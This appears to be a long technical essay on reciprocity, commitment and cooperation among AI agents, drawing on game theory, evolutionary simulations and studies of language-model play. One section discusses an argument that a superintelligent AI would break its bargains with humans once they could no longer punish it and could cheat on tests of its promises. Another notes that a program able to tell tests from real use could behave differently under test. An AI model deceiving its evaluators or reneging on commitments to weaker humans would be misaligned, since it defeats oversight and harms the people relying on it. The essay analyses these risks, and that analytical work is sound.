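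Other programs search for a proof that their opponent will cooperate with them. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyses one called DupocBot, which defects unless it finds a sufficiently short proof. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the length limit is high enough. Each seems to need the other's proof first, but Löb's theorem, a result in logic, removes this circularity. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) found that language models can write programs that analyse and adapt to an opponent's code, so researchers can now test these ideas in practice.

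In a single round, these programs need commitment for a different reason than tit-for-tat does. They lose nothing by refusing a counterpart that refuses, but without commitment they have an incentive to refuse one that is certain to send. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that the commitment must also be conditional, since an unconditional promise to send files gives the other side no reason to send any back.

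### Rejecting an unfair offer

Bargaining over a single offer shows most clearly what commitment can add. A proposer offers an agent 1 unit out of 100 and would keep the other 99. The agent considers 50 a fair share, but if it rejects the offer, both get nothing.

If the responder accepts with probability 50/99, or about 50.5%, the proposer gets 50 on average, the same as from a fair offer. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, suggests a slightly lower probability, so that an unfair offer earns the proposer a little less than a fair one. His formula divides the proposer's fair share by the amount the proposer would keep and raises the result to the power 1.01.

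| Offer | Chance that the agent accepts | Proposer's average | Agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 40 | 83.2% | 49.9 | 33.3 |
| 20 | 62.2% | 49.8 | 12.4 |
| 1 | 50.2% | 49.7 | 0.5 |

A proposer that knows this policy does best by offering 50, and the agent can't do better than accept 50. The two policies therefore form a Nash equilibrium, but not a subgame-perfect one. Once the proposer has offered 1, accepting brings 1 and rejecting brings 0, so an agent that rejects 49.8% of the time gives up about half a unit on average. Subgame perfection requires the agent to accept every positive offer, and a proposer that expects this will offer 1.

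With the right probability of forgiving, a generous tit-for-tat agent recovers in later rounds whatever it loses by punishing. When there is only a single offer, the agent has no later rounds in which to recover the loss.

The gradual slope protects agents whose ideas of fairness differ slightly. If the proposer offers 49 and sincerely thinks that is fair, the agent still accepts 98% of the time, whereas refusing everything below 50 would leave both with nothing. People punish more severely than this. In one experiment Yudkowsky cites, they accepted $1 out of $10 only 20% of the time, which left the proposer with $1.80 on average.

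Giving up subgame perfection also allows clearly unfair threats. A program that rejects every offer below 99 is in Nash equilibrium with a proposer that offers 99. Yudkowsky suggests that the proposer meet such a demand only about half the time, so that nobody gains by building the program. This works if the program's designer anticipates the response, but if the designer has already built in the demand without considering it, the two sides lose the deal about half the time.

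### What the other side can check

A threat in code deters only a counterpart that believes the code will run. Duclaux and colleagues consider programs that receive partial information about each other. They prove that if each side can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other side but makes any other move, programs that don't randomise can support only the Nash equilibria of the original game. In a single prisoner's dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection.

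Testing a program from outside may not be enough to rule out such a swap, because a tester sees only how the program responds to the test cases, and it can behave differently elsewhere. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing deters bad behavior only if the program can't distinguish a real interaction from a test.

In repeated dealings, the other side can also learn from experience whether a threat is real, but only by provoking it. A rival bidder that is unsure whether an agent plays tit-for-tat or always holds its price can undercut once, hold its own price at the next tender and watch the response. At δ = 0.9, the rival loses a total of 0.7 if the agent retaliates. If the agent doesn't, the rival can undercut at every later tender and gains 18.2. The test is worthwhile if the rival sees more than about a 4% chance that the agent always holds its price. A tit-for-tat agent that cannot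 show its code should therefore expect an occasional test, and each test starts a round of punishment.

### Overrides and outside enforcement

Operators can retrain or overrule an agent, which brings back the decision that the program was supposed to remove. An operator who sees their agent about to reject an offer of 1 would rather have 1 than nothing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that commitments may be credible only to the extent that humans cannot intervene, which gives people a reason to hand more control to AI agents.

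Under Yudkowsky's formula, offering 1 becomes profitable if the operator reverses just 1% of the agent's rejections. A designer who expects the operator to reverse 20% of them can compensate by programming the agent to accept about 38% of the time instead of 50.2%. But if the operator reverses a rejection whenever accepting would earn more, every positive offer is accepted. The agent and its operator should then be treated as one player, and subgame perfection is the right test for that player.

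Enforcement outside the agent avoids part of this problem. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system in which an agent must attach to each action a machine-checkable proof that the action respects an agreed contract. A separate program, the Airlock, checks the proof before it lets the action run. Both parties verify the Airlock's software in advance, so neither has to inspect or trust the other's agent. In the paper's example, a travel agency's agent arranges a trip for a family, and the Airlock holds a €300 payment. The Airlock releases the money when the agent proves that the bookings and visa are in place, and refunds it if the visa is refused or the deadline passes.

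Agents exchanging files could each leave a deposit with such a system. An agent saves 1 by refusing to send a file, so the prospect of losing a deposit larger than 1 would deter refusal even in a single round, and no injured agent would have to punish anyone. The parties would still have to write down correctly what they want. Ciliberto and colleagues develop the system only for one agent under one contract.

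Outside enforcement is compatible with subgame perfection. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts with payments between players can each support, in subgame-perfect equilibrium, any outcome that all players prefer to a Nash equilibrium of the original game. In the paper's experiments with language models, contracts and mediators were the most effective.

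### Incompatible commitments

If commitment gives one side an advantage, both sides have a reason to commit first. Kokotajlo (2019) warns in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents which commit too soon can bring about disastrous outcomes. In the scheduling agents' game of chicken, an agent that insists gets 4 if its counterpart gives way and 0 otherwise. An agent that gives way gets 3 if its counterpart also gives way and 1 otherwise. Insisting is therefore better on average if the counterpart is more than 50% likely to give way. If both agents think the other is that likely to give way, and both commit to insisting before checking what the other has done, the machine stalls and both get 0.

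*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk) describes two AIs that, before either can see the other's commitment, each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. They could instead promise to back down if their demands clash, but each may prefer an unconditional demand because it fears the other would exploit this promise by demanding more.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) proposes renegotiation programs, which leave the agents' demands unchanged but make conflict less harmful. Each program contains a default policy and a proposal for improving on the outcome if the defaults lead to conflict. If the proposals match, the programs carry out the improvement. Otherwise, they follow their defaults. The scheduling agents might agree to run both jobs slowly, for 0.5 each, whenever they would otherwise stall the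 machine.

This makes both sides better off if they would have clashed anyway, but it also makes insisting less risky. Insisting is now the better choice if the counterpart is more than 1/3 likely to give way, whereas before the likelihood had to be more than 1/2. The Center on Long-Term Risk recognises this danger and expects agents to join such a scheme only if joining doesn't encourage the other side to demand more. Researchers haven't settled how an agent could check that.

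### Punishing by mistake

A committed agent also carries out punishments triggered by a mistake. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites Red Lobster's "Endless Shrimp" offer, which some have blamed for the restaurant chain's bankruptcy, as a commitment gone wrong. It adds that commitments triggered by a few agents could cascade through a network.

Even when punishment is credible, a mistake can end cooperation, as it does under grim trigger in the bidding game. But mistakes weaken the case for using Nash equilibrium instead of subgame perfection. Without mistakes, a designer can ignore histories that never occur. If mistakes can produce any history, the designer should account in advance for the harm a policy would do by responding badly to one of them.

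That loss is large for tit-for-tat. If each move in the file exchange goes wrong 1% of the time, two tit-for-tat agents average 1 a round. If a designer replaced one of them with an agent that always tries to send, the new agent would average about 1.95. With these mistakes, tit-for-tat is no longer a Nash equilibrium, even between committed programs. Programs that can read each other can avoid this by refusing to cooperate with any program that doesn't retaliate. When programs can't read each other, mistakes make the two standards nearly the same.

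### Renegotiating a punishment

Subgame perfection may be too weak a test of credibility, because it rules out punishments that one player would abandon alone but not those that both would agree to abandon. After a defection between two grim-trigger agents, neither gains by cooperating alone, but both would gain by agreeing to resume cooperation. If they expect to reach that agreement, the threat of punishment no longer deters defection.

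In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) call a subgame-perfect equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuations is worse for both players than another of its continuations. Their prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as the file exchange. At δ = 0.9, resuming cooperation immediately is worth 20 to each agent. The table gives the totals from the start of the punishment if the agents carry it out instead.

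| Rule | Injured agent | Offender | Do both prefer to skip the punishment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 18 | 18 | Yes |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 21 | 17 | No |

In Farrell and Maskin's solution, the offender cooperates while the injured player defects. Contrite tit-for-tat does this for one round. The injured agent receives a file without sending one, so it has no reason to forgo the punishment. The same holds for the bidding and scheduling agents wherever contrite tit-for-tat is subgame-perfect.

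Some games don't have such a convenient punishment. In Farrell and Maskin's model of two firms competing on price, an efficient division of the profits is renegotiation-proof only if each firm gets almost a third. They also give an example in which only the equilibrium of the single round survives renegotiation.

A commitment protects against renegotiation only if the two operators cannot jointly replace their programs. Preventing a joint replacement is harder than preventing either operator from acting alone, because both have a reason to make the change. A designer who can't prevent it should choose a punishment that benefits the injured side.

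### When one side grows stronger

Reciprocity depends on each side having something to lose. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an essay from If Anyone Builds It on the risks of superintelligent AI, argues that an AI would have no practical reason to keep a bargain with humans who could no longer punish it. The essay cites European colonists who broke treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist.

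In the file exchange, an agent's growing power can change both the payoffs and the future. Suppose one agent learns to produce most of the data itself, so that the other's file is worth 1.2 to it instead of 3. Sending its own file still lowers its payoff by 1. The threat of losing future files now deters it from withholding its own only if δ is at least 0.83, up from 1/3. If the other's file is worth less than 1 to it, the threat doesn't deter it at any δ.

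The stronger agent may also become able to replace its counterpart. If there is a 30% chance of this before each new round, a discount factor of 0.9 falls to 0.63, which is still high enough for cooperation at the original payoffs. If the chance is 70%, the factor falls to 0.27, which is too low. If both sides know exactly when the stronger agent will gain this ability, cooperation can unravel from that date back to the present, as it does with a known last round.

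A binding commitment made while the two are still equal could solve this, but only if the weaker side can verify it. The essay argues that humans couldn't tell whether an AI's promise would still bind it after it became superintelligent, and that an AI intelligent enough to supply convincing tests might also be able to cheat on them. It makes an exception for agents that can understand each other's reasoning, as in the program games.

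The main reply is that the stronger party may still need someone else's cooperation. Suppose its old partner's file is now worth only 0.5, so it loses 0.5 a round by keeping its promise. If a second partner, whose exchange is worth 2 a round, would leave after seeing the promise broken, the stronger agent does better by keeping it. Institutions can have the same effect. Ciliberto and colleagues note that people have long cooperated without knowing each other's intentions because contracts and the institutions behind them made breaches costly. The essay itself acknowledges that some European groups mostly kept their treaties.

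This reply is convincing as long as the stronger party depends on its other partners and can't overpower the institution. The essay is about an AI that no longer needs those partners and can overpower the institution, and no reciprocal rule would restore the incentive in that case. An institution therefore has to bind the stronger party early, for example by holding a deposit that the stronger party still values and can't seize later.

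### Which standard fits which agent

Nash equilibrium between policies is the right standard when the programs stay fixed for the whole interaction, each side can verify how the other's program will behave, and operators can't override the programs. Designers must also include likely mistakes when they calculate the payoffs. If a fair division matters in a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, designers should use this standard, because no credible threat can secure a fair division. They still need some protection against incompatible demands.

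Subgame perfection is the better standard when an agent or its operator can reconsider after each round, or when a counterpart knows the agent only by its past behavior. If the two sides can also agree to change their programs after a defection, the punishment should be renegotiation-proof as well.

Most agents that deal repeatedly with strangers are closer to the second case. For them, credible punishment often requires little sacrifice. In the bidding game, contrite tit-for-tat is subgame-perfect and weakly renegotiation-proof when δ is at least 2/3, the same threshold at which plain tit-for-tat becomes a Nash equilibrium. A designer whose agents share a reliable record of bids therefore gains nothing by relying on a commitment to tit-for-tat instead.

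## Which rules survive learning, evolution and exploiters

Credibility describes play between two agents that follow the same rule. A default policy also has to deal with unfamiliar agents, some of which follow other rules, learn as they go, or try to take more than an equal share.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod ran the first large tests of this kind around 1980. Game theorists submitted programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the bidding game's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the first tournament, 14 submitted programs and one that moved at random each played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself. Tit-for-tat, entered by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, came first with an average of about 2.5 points a round. The second tournament drew 62 programs from entrants who knew the results of the first, and the length of its matches was decided by chance.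 Tit-for-tat won again.

Tit-for-tat won even though it never earns more than its opponent in a match, because it defects only after the opponent has. It has to score well across many matches, so its rank depends on the other players and on the payoffs. Suppose that tit-for-tat, a permanent defector and two unconditional cooperators play long matches, each also meeting a copy of itself. Tit-for-tat's average scores per round add up to 3 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 10, and the defector's to 1 + 1 + 5 + 5 = 12. If a second tit-for-tat player replaces one of the cooperators, tit-for-tat's total is still 10, but the defector's falls to 8. With the original players and a temptation payoff of 3.5 instead of 5, the defector's total would be 9, and tit-for-tat would win.

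Tit-for-two-tats would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. In the second it came only 24th, because some of the new programs tested whether opponents would let defections pass. Axelrod recalculated the second tournament with six different mixes of entrants, and tit-for-tat won in five of them, so its success was not a fluke. But these matches had no mistaken moves, so they did not test tit-for-tat's worst weakness, which is how it handles errors.

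### Extortion

In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson found rules that let one player dictate how the two players share the gains from cooperation. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) quotes their description of such a rule as a "simple ultimatum". With one of these rules, Extort-2, a player's earnings above a threshold are twice its opponent's, according to *A Predictive Strategy for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2020). In the bidding game the threshold is 1, the payoff from mutual undercutting.

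| My last move | Rival's last move | Chance that I hold my price | Change from my last move | (My payoff − 1) − 2 × (rival's payoff − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held | Held | 8/9 | −1/9 | −2 |
| Held | Undercut | 1/2 | −1/2 | −9 |
| Undercut | Held | 1/3 | +1/3 | 6 |
| Undercut | Undercut | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth column is the agent's chance of holding its price next round minus its last move, with holding counted as 1 and undercutting as 0. Over many rounds these differences must average zero, since otherwise the agent would hold more and more often, or less and less, without limit. The last column is always 18 times the fourth, so it also averages zero. The extortioner's average gain over 1 is therefore exactly twice its rival's, whatever the rival does and however much it remembers. Press and Dyson called such rules zero-determinant strategies, after a matrix calculation in their proof.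 Tit-for-tat is also one, but it makes the two gains equal.

The next table gives long-run averages for Extort-2 in the bidding game, without mistakes.

| Rival | Rival's average | Extortioner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat, contrite tit-for-tat or grim trigger | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1.63 | 2.25 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/3 | 1.85 | 2.71 |
| Learner that still holds its price half the time, at random | 1.74 | 2.47 |
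| Learner that has come to hold its price always | 2.25 | 3.50 |

Tit-for-tat enforces equal gains, while Extort-2 enforces a gain double its opponent's, so both conditions hold only when both gains are zero. Starting from a round of mutual cooperation, the pair takes about 13 rounds on average to reach permanent undercutting. The generous agent keeps some cooperation going with Extort-2 and earns more than tit-for-tat does, but the split is unequal. Extort-2 beats its opponents in these matches but earns less than the 3 it would have earned against every fixed rule in the table by always holding its price.

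Extortion works against a learner. Whenever the learner raises its own payoff by changing its play, the extortioner gains twice as much. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) notes that the best reply to an extortioner is to cooperate always, which gives the extortioner more than R. An agent that simply adapts to its counterpart therefore ends up benefiting an extortioner.

A learner that understood the situation could refuse to cooperate with the extortioner. *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) stresses the value here of a theory of mind, a model of what the other player is trying to do. A period of undercutting lowers the extortioner's payoff more than the refuser's, so an extortioner that monitors its own results may switch to a fairer rule. If the extortioner is a fixed program that nobody monitors, refusal just lowers the refuser's payoff from 2.25 to 1. The refuser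 faces the same problem as a player who receives an unfair offer, except that it can change its mind in the next round.

Evidence on whether people give in to extortion is mixed. A laboratory experiment by Christian Hilbe and colleagues appeared to refute the prediction that they do, but *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) later reported that extortion did better.

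Extortion does poorly within a single population because extortioners meet each other. Two extortioners each earn 1, while two tit-for-tat players each earn 3. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) shows that extortionate strategies are not evolutionarily stable and evolve into less coercive ones. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) finds that extortion does much better when the two players come from separate populations. For example, if buying agents deal only with selling agents, an extortionate buyer never meets another buyer and can profit as long as the sellers adapt and it does not.

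### Populations that imitate success

Developers copy rules that work and drop the rest, much as successful strategies spread in evolutionary models. Which rule spreads depends first on the ratio of the cost of cooperating to its benefit, c/b.

Baek and colleagues simulated populations of 100 players in donation games, with a 1% error rate and mutations so rare that at most two rules were present at a time. When players could use only the four reactive rules that don't randomise, the population cycled. A single tit-for-tat player took over a population of permanent defectors with probability 0.013, only slightly above the 0.01 for a mutant with no advantage. Unconditional cooperators then replaced tit-for-tat, because they don't retaliate after mistakes, and defectors replaced the cooperators. In one typical setting, the population spent 62% of its time in permanent defection.

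Baek and colleagues then allowed rules to randomise and to depend on a player's own last move, and calculated which rule weak selection favours most.

| c/b | Reactive rules | Memory-one rules |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Generous tit-for-tat | A variant of win-stay, lose-shift |
| 0.25 to 0.4 | A rule that cooperates only occasionally, after a defection | A variant of win-stay, lose-shift |
| 0.4 to about 0.45 | Always defect | A variant of win-stay, lose-shift |
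| Above about 0.45 | Always defect | First a rule that cooperates only after being exploited, then always defect |

At the file exchange's ratio of 1/3, there is almost no cooperation unless agents remember their own moves. Randomising did not always help. When cooperation required little sacrifice, plain win-stay, lose-shift did better in a population without randomisers, because approximate versions of it take longer to recover from an error. Above a ratio of 1/2, permanent defectors exploit win-stay, lose-shift, as they do in the bidding game.

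The payoffs so far have been fixed, but *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2014) lets them evolve along with the strategies. It also uses 100 players and starts from the file exchange's payoffs, a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1. Once strategies had settled, mutations could raise or lower the benefit by up to 0.1. In the main example, the benefit changed by 1.25 for each unit change in cost. Cooperators gain from a larger exchange, so costs and benefits both rose. At a cost of 5, the benefit is 8 and mutual cooperation yields 3 instead of 2, but the benefit has fallen from 3 times the cost to 1.6 times.

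That ratio decides which rules are robust, meaning that selection favours no mutant against them. By Stewart and Plotkin's formulas, about 71% of the memory-one rules that cooperate after mutual cooperation are robust at the starting payoffs, compared with 13% of those that defect after mutual defection. At a cost of 5, the shares are 26% and 27%. As expected, defection took over in the simulations, and average payoffs often fell even though cooperation would have yielded more than ever.

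The outcome depends on which payoffs can change. If benefits grow without cooperators having to give up more, cooperation survives. If a lone cooperator can recover part of the benefit it has lost, the game eventually becomes chicken and the players take turns. When agents choose how much to exchange, a bigger deal is safer only if the benefit grows at least in proportion to what they give up.

Martin Nowak's August 2026 paper, *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, reports far more optimistic results. In its standard setting, 1,000 players each choose one random opponent per generation, then either copy a more successful player or, 1% of the time, adopt a new rule. New rules are often close to deterministic, because each probability of cooperating has a two-in-three chance of being either 0.0001 or 0.9999. Memory-one rules reached the maximum payoff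 in every prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt that Nowak tried, and rules with two rounds of memory also did so in chicken. In the donation game, cooperation held up to a c/b of 0.997.

Memory-one rules fail in many games of chicken where taking turns gives a higher payoff than mutual cooperation. The population gets stuck with rules that let one player keep the better role for long stretches, and rules that swap roles every round cannot invade. The payoffs for the scheduling agents and the other three examples are outside the range where this happens.

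Population size explains much of the gap between these results. At a c/b of about 0.95, players that remembered two rounds cooperated 54% of the time in populations of 100, 97% in populations of 1,000 and 99% in populations of 10,000. Cooperation usually ends when reciprocators drift into rules that are too lenient. In a large population, frequent mutation maintains a mixture of rules that slows this drift, while in a small one it only disrupts cooperation. Frequent mutation also produces the tit-for-tat-like rules that end spells of defection, and in one set of runs it cut the average spell from around 100,000 generations to a few hundred.

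The results also depend on which mutant rules are introduced. Baek and colleagues drew new rules evenly from all possible probabilities, which produced mostly rules too random to last. When they drew probabilities near 0 and 1 more often and cut the error rate to 0.01%, they too found much more cooperation at intermediate costs. Lesigang and colleagues' simulations also favoured rules that random variation produces easily.

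Stewart and Plotkin's collapse might not happen in a large population either. Under their main assumptions, c/b rises towards 0.8 but never passes it, and Nowak's populations cooperate at that ratio. However, neither paper tests evolving payoffs in a large population. Nowak's result also doesn't identify a single default rule, because a whole community of rules that keep up mutual cooperation and correct mistakes survives. A market with a dozen agents from three developers may behave more like the small populations.

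### Learning from one's own experience

A reinforcement learner tries moves and keeps those that have led to high payoffs, rather than copying others. If it remembers only the last round, it faces four situations, one for each possible outcome of that round. In each, it estimates the discounted total payoff that follows from cooperating and from defecting. It usually picks the move with the higher estimate, but occasionally explores by choosing at random.

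A learner that explores reaches situations that steady cooperation would never produce, so it finds out whether punishing is worthwhile. This amounts to running the one-shot deviation test by trial and error. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a pair of rules is stable under this kind of learning if each prescribed move is strictly the best in its situation.

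Tit-for-tat cannot meet that condition. In the earlier file exchange, the best reply to it is either always to send or never to send, depending on δ, so a learner stops reciprocating. Usui and Ueda found only the exception already derived, where payoffs are additive and δ has exactly the right value, and even there the learner is indifferent to whether it reciprocates.

Their own simulation shows how win-stay, lose-shift differs. With payoffs of 6, 4, 1 and 0 and δ at 0.9, a learner facing that rule can expect a total of 40 from cooperating after mutual cooperation, compared with 39.3 from defecting. If the two players' last moves differed, it can expect 37 from defecting and 33.3 from cooperating. The learner therefore has its own incentive to punish, and a smaller one to cooperate.

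Exploration changes the thresholds. Geng and colleagues' formulas give these values of δ at which each rule is stable in the file exchange.

| Share of moves chosen at random | Grim trigger | Win-stay, lose-shift | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | Above 0.33 | Above 0.50 | None |
| 1% | 0.34 to 0.995 | Above 0.51 | None |
| 10% | 0.39 to 0.97 | Above 0.65 | None |

Grim trigger survives learning only if the agents' patience, δ, stays below an upper limit. Two agents locked in defection can escape if both happen to cooperate in the same round. A very patient learner will therefore abandon the punishment and keep cooperating, in case its counterpart explores at that moment. Geng and colleagues ran simulations with a benefit of 5, a cost of 1 and a δ of 0.999, which is above the limit for grim trigger. Agents that started out always defecting moved to win-stay, lose-shift.

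Permanent defection is also stable at any δ, so learners need some luck to leave it. Updating from small batches of experience helps, because noisy estimates sometimes make cooperation look better than it is. In a one-round stag hunt, learners that update this way spend more time cooperating than defecting if R + S is larger than T + P. For the agents with the joint job, R + S is 4 and T + P is 5, so they would mostly take the small job.

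Tit-for-tat does appear when agents learn by comparing whole rules. Geng and colleagues also had agents choose among 100 reactive rules according to each rule's long-run payoff. Play moved from permanent defection through tit-for-tat to a generous version that forgives 24% of defections, then entered a cycle in which nearly everyone cooperated. Agents that learn this way don't evaluate whether a particular act of punishment was worthwhile. The two kinds of learning differ in the same way as a Nash equilibrium and a subgame-perfect one.

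Strangers who meet only once can learn to reciprocate if they see each other's reputations. In Geng and colleagues' model, agents refuse to help anyone with a bad reputation and learn whether to help the rest. Helping is stable if δ times the chance of seeing a reputation exceeds c/b. In the file exchange with δ at 0.9, that chance must exceed 37%. But if a reputation depends only on the last move, a justified refusal damages it as much as an exploitative one. Eight richer norms avoid this, as the standings in contrite tit-for-tat do.

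### Anticipating the other agent's learning

An ordinary learner treats its counterpart's rule as fixed during each update. Suppose two such agents exchange files at δ = 0.9, and A sends 20 percentage points more often after a file than after a refusal. Each file B sends then lowers B's payoff by 1 and adds back 0.2 × 3 × 0.9 = 0.54 through A's response, so B learns to send less. If A widened the gap beyond 37 points, B would learn to send more, but A has no reason to widen it if it looks only at B's present behaviour.

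In Jakob Foerster and colleagues' LOLA (2018), short for learning with opponent-learning awareness, each agent predicts how the other will update its rule, then adjusts its own rule to maximise its payoff after that update. Two LOLA agents learned something close to tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where ordinary learners, which don't make this prediction, ended up defecting.

The same foresight can be used to exploit others. M-FOS, a 2022 successor that needs no explicit model of how the other agent updates, learned on its own to extort ordinary learners. Advantage Alignment, which Juan Duque and colleagues presented in 2025, simplifies the approach. It makes an agent more likely to take actions that benefit its counterpart when their dealings so far have gone well for the agent. Duque and colleagues report that it achieves strong cooperation and resists exploitation.

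Marissa Weis and colleagues (2026) dropped the separate machinery and trained sequence models, the kind of network behind language models, against a varied set of partners. The models learned to adapt to a new partner during play, which left them open to extortion, as with any learner. When two such agents each tried to shape the other's adaptation, the mutual pressure led them to cooperate. This cooperation may not carry over to strangers, a problem Stastny and colleagues found with separately trained agents.

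### Inferring what kind of partner it is

A more direct approach is to estimate what kind of agent the counterpart is. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) built an agent that does this, the Bayesian Reciprocator. It values its own payoff plus the other player's payoff multiplied by the probability it assigns to that player also being a Bayesian Reciprocator.

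Their illustration uses the file exchange's payoffs. Sending is worth −1 + 3B to an agent with belief B, so the agent sends when B is above 1/3. B starts at 0.5. In the simplest case, the remaining probability is split equally between a selfish type that never sends and an altruist that always does. Suppose moves go wrong 2.5% of the time. If the counterpart opens by sending, B rises to about 0.66. If it opens by refusing, B drops to about 0.02, because only the selfish type is likely to do that, and the agent refuses in turn.

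A refusal means something different when the agent itself has just refused, because another reciprocator would then refuse too. The agent accounts for this by working out what the counterpart should believe, given everything both have seen. It can therefore tell retaliation from exploitation without tracking each player's standing, and one accident doesn't outweigh a long history of cooperation. The agent also doesn't have to act against its own preferences to punish, because once it believes the counterpart is unlikely to be a reciprocator, refusing is the move it values most in the current round.

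Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the Bayesian Reciprocator in evolving populations of ten. In one environment, the costs, benefits and number of options changed with every interaction, so tit-for-tat had no clear move to copy. With a 2.5% error rate, the Bayesian Reciprocator became the most common type once pairs interacted at least three times. When pairs interacted nine times, it stayed ahead of selfish players at error rates up to about 30%.

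The Bayesian Reciprocator also played the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, its generous version, win-stay-lose-shift, extortioners and unconditional players. Without it, the leading cooperative rule was win-stay-lose-shift when players moved simultaneously and Forgiver, which retaliates once and then offers cooperation again, when they alternated. The Bayesian Reciprocator, with the same settings throughout, was the most common type under both timings for nearly all the parameter values tested. It also sustained cooperation at error rates and benefit-to-cost ratios where defection replaced the fixed rules.

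Misperception hurts reciprocity more than accidents do, because two agents that have seen different things draw different conclusions while each assumes the other agrees. When players met only once and judged each other by public conduct, selfish types took over when the share of wrong observations reached 7.5%.

The tournaments also favored the agent because its initial beliefs covered exactly the types that took part in each one. An agent in an open market has no such list. The Bayesian Reciprocator gives full weight only to partners it identifies as other Bayesian Reciprocators, so it may mistake a well-meaning stranger for a selfish one if the stranger follows a different rule or has a different idea of a fair split.

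## How language-model agents reciprocate

Many agents in an open market may be language models, which may have no explicitly programmed rule for reciprocating. A model reads a description of the game and the moves so far, then produces its next move. How it responds to a defection depends on its training and instructions, so researchers have to infer its rule from its play.

### Two rates of cooperation

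The usual way to measure a model's reciprocity is to count how often it cooperates after the other side has cooperated and how often after the other side has defected. These rates estimate the two probabilities that define a reactive rule. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) defines the degree of reciprocity as the first probability minus the second. This difference is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for both a player that always cooperates and one that always defects, so it doesn't distinguish between those two players. *SODE* (2026) compares a model's cooperation with generous partners and with extortionate ones, which measures how the model adapts over a whole match.

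In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) measured both rates for 25 models from seven developers. The April study covers 38 games, including auctions, bargaining and coordination, but the rates come only from its ten cooperation games. Four of these are prisoner's dilemmas, one of which has the same payoffs as the bidding game. Each prompt labelled the moves with neutral letters and gave the rules, the full history and the total number of rounds, usually ten.

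Affonso had 16 mostly cheaper models play each other, copies of themselves, and fixed rules such as tit-for-tat, with five trials of each combination. In a second design, nine frontier models played only against fixed rules, with one trial of each combination.

| Model | Opponents | Cooperation overall | After the other cooperated | After the other defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Fixed rules | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
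| Gemini 3 Flash | Models and fixed rules | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Fixed rules | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | Fixed rules | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Fixed rules | 48.4% | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Models and fixed rules | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Models and fixed rules | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Models and fixed rules | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

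Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall rate of the 25 models, and GPT-5 Nano had the lowest. The models differed much less in coordination and competition.

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 68% of the rounds where it could respond to an opponent's move, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Some of this gap comes from their opponents. Opus was responding to cooperation in 72% of those rounds, and Haiku in only 50%. If Haiku had met cooperation as often as Opus did, but kept its own rates of cooperating after cooperation and after defection, it would have cooperated about 51% of the time.

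Affonso compares Claude Opus 4.6 to tit-for-tat and the Gemini 3 models, which forgave less than 3% of defections, to grim trigger. The second comparison is weak because tit-for-tat never cooperates straight after a defection either, so on this measure Gemini 3 Flash is closer to tit-for-tat than Opus is. The two rules differ in how they respond once the other side returns to cooperation. GPT-4.1 also forgave less than 3% of defections, yet Affonso groups it with Opus. GPT-5 Nano came close to always defecting, and Llama 3.3 70B did the opposite of reciprocating.

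### The last round, new versions and bargaining

The models knew when each game would end. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 56.9% of last rounds, about the same as in the round before, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 54.1% to zero and GPT-4.1 from 47.1% to 1.5%. People typically cooperate in 10–20% of last rounds. Affonso suggests the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but they may just not reason backwards from the end. GPT-5 Nano always defected, which is the optimal strategy under backward induction in a prisoner's dilemma with a known end, so its low score need not reflect poor reasoning.

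A high cooperation rate late in the game is evidence against backward induction only if the models know when the game will end. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models cooperated 89–95% of the time through round 15, but nobody had told them it was the last round. A correction to the paper withdrew its earlier comparison with backward induction.

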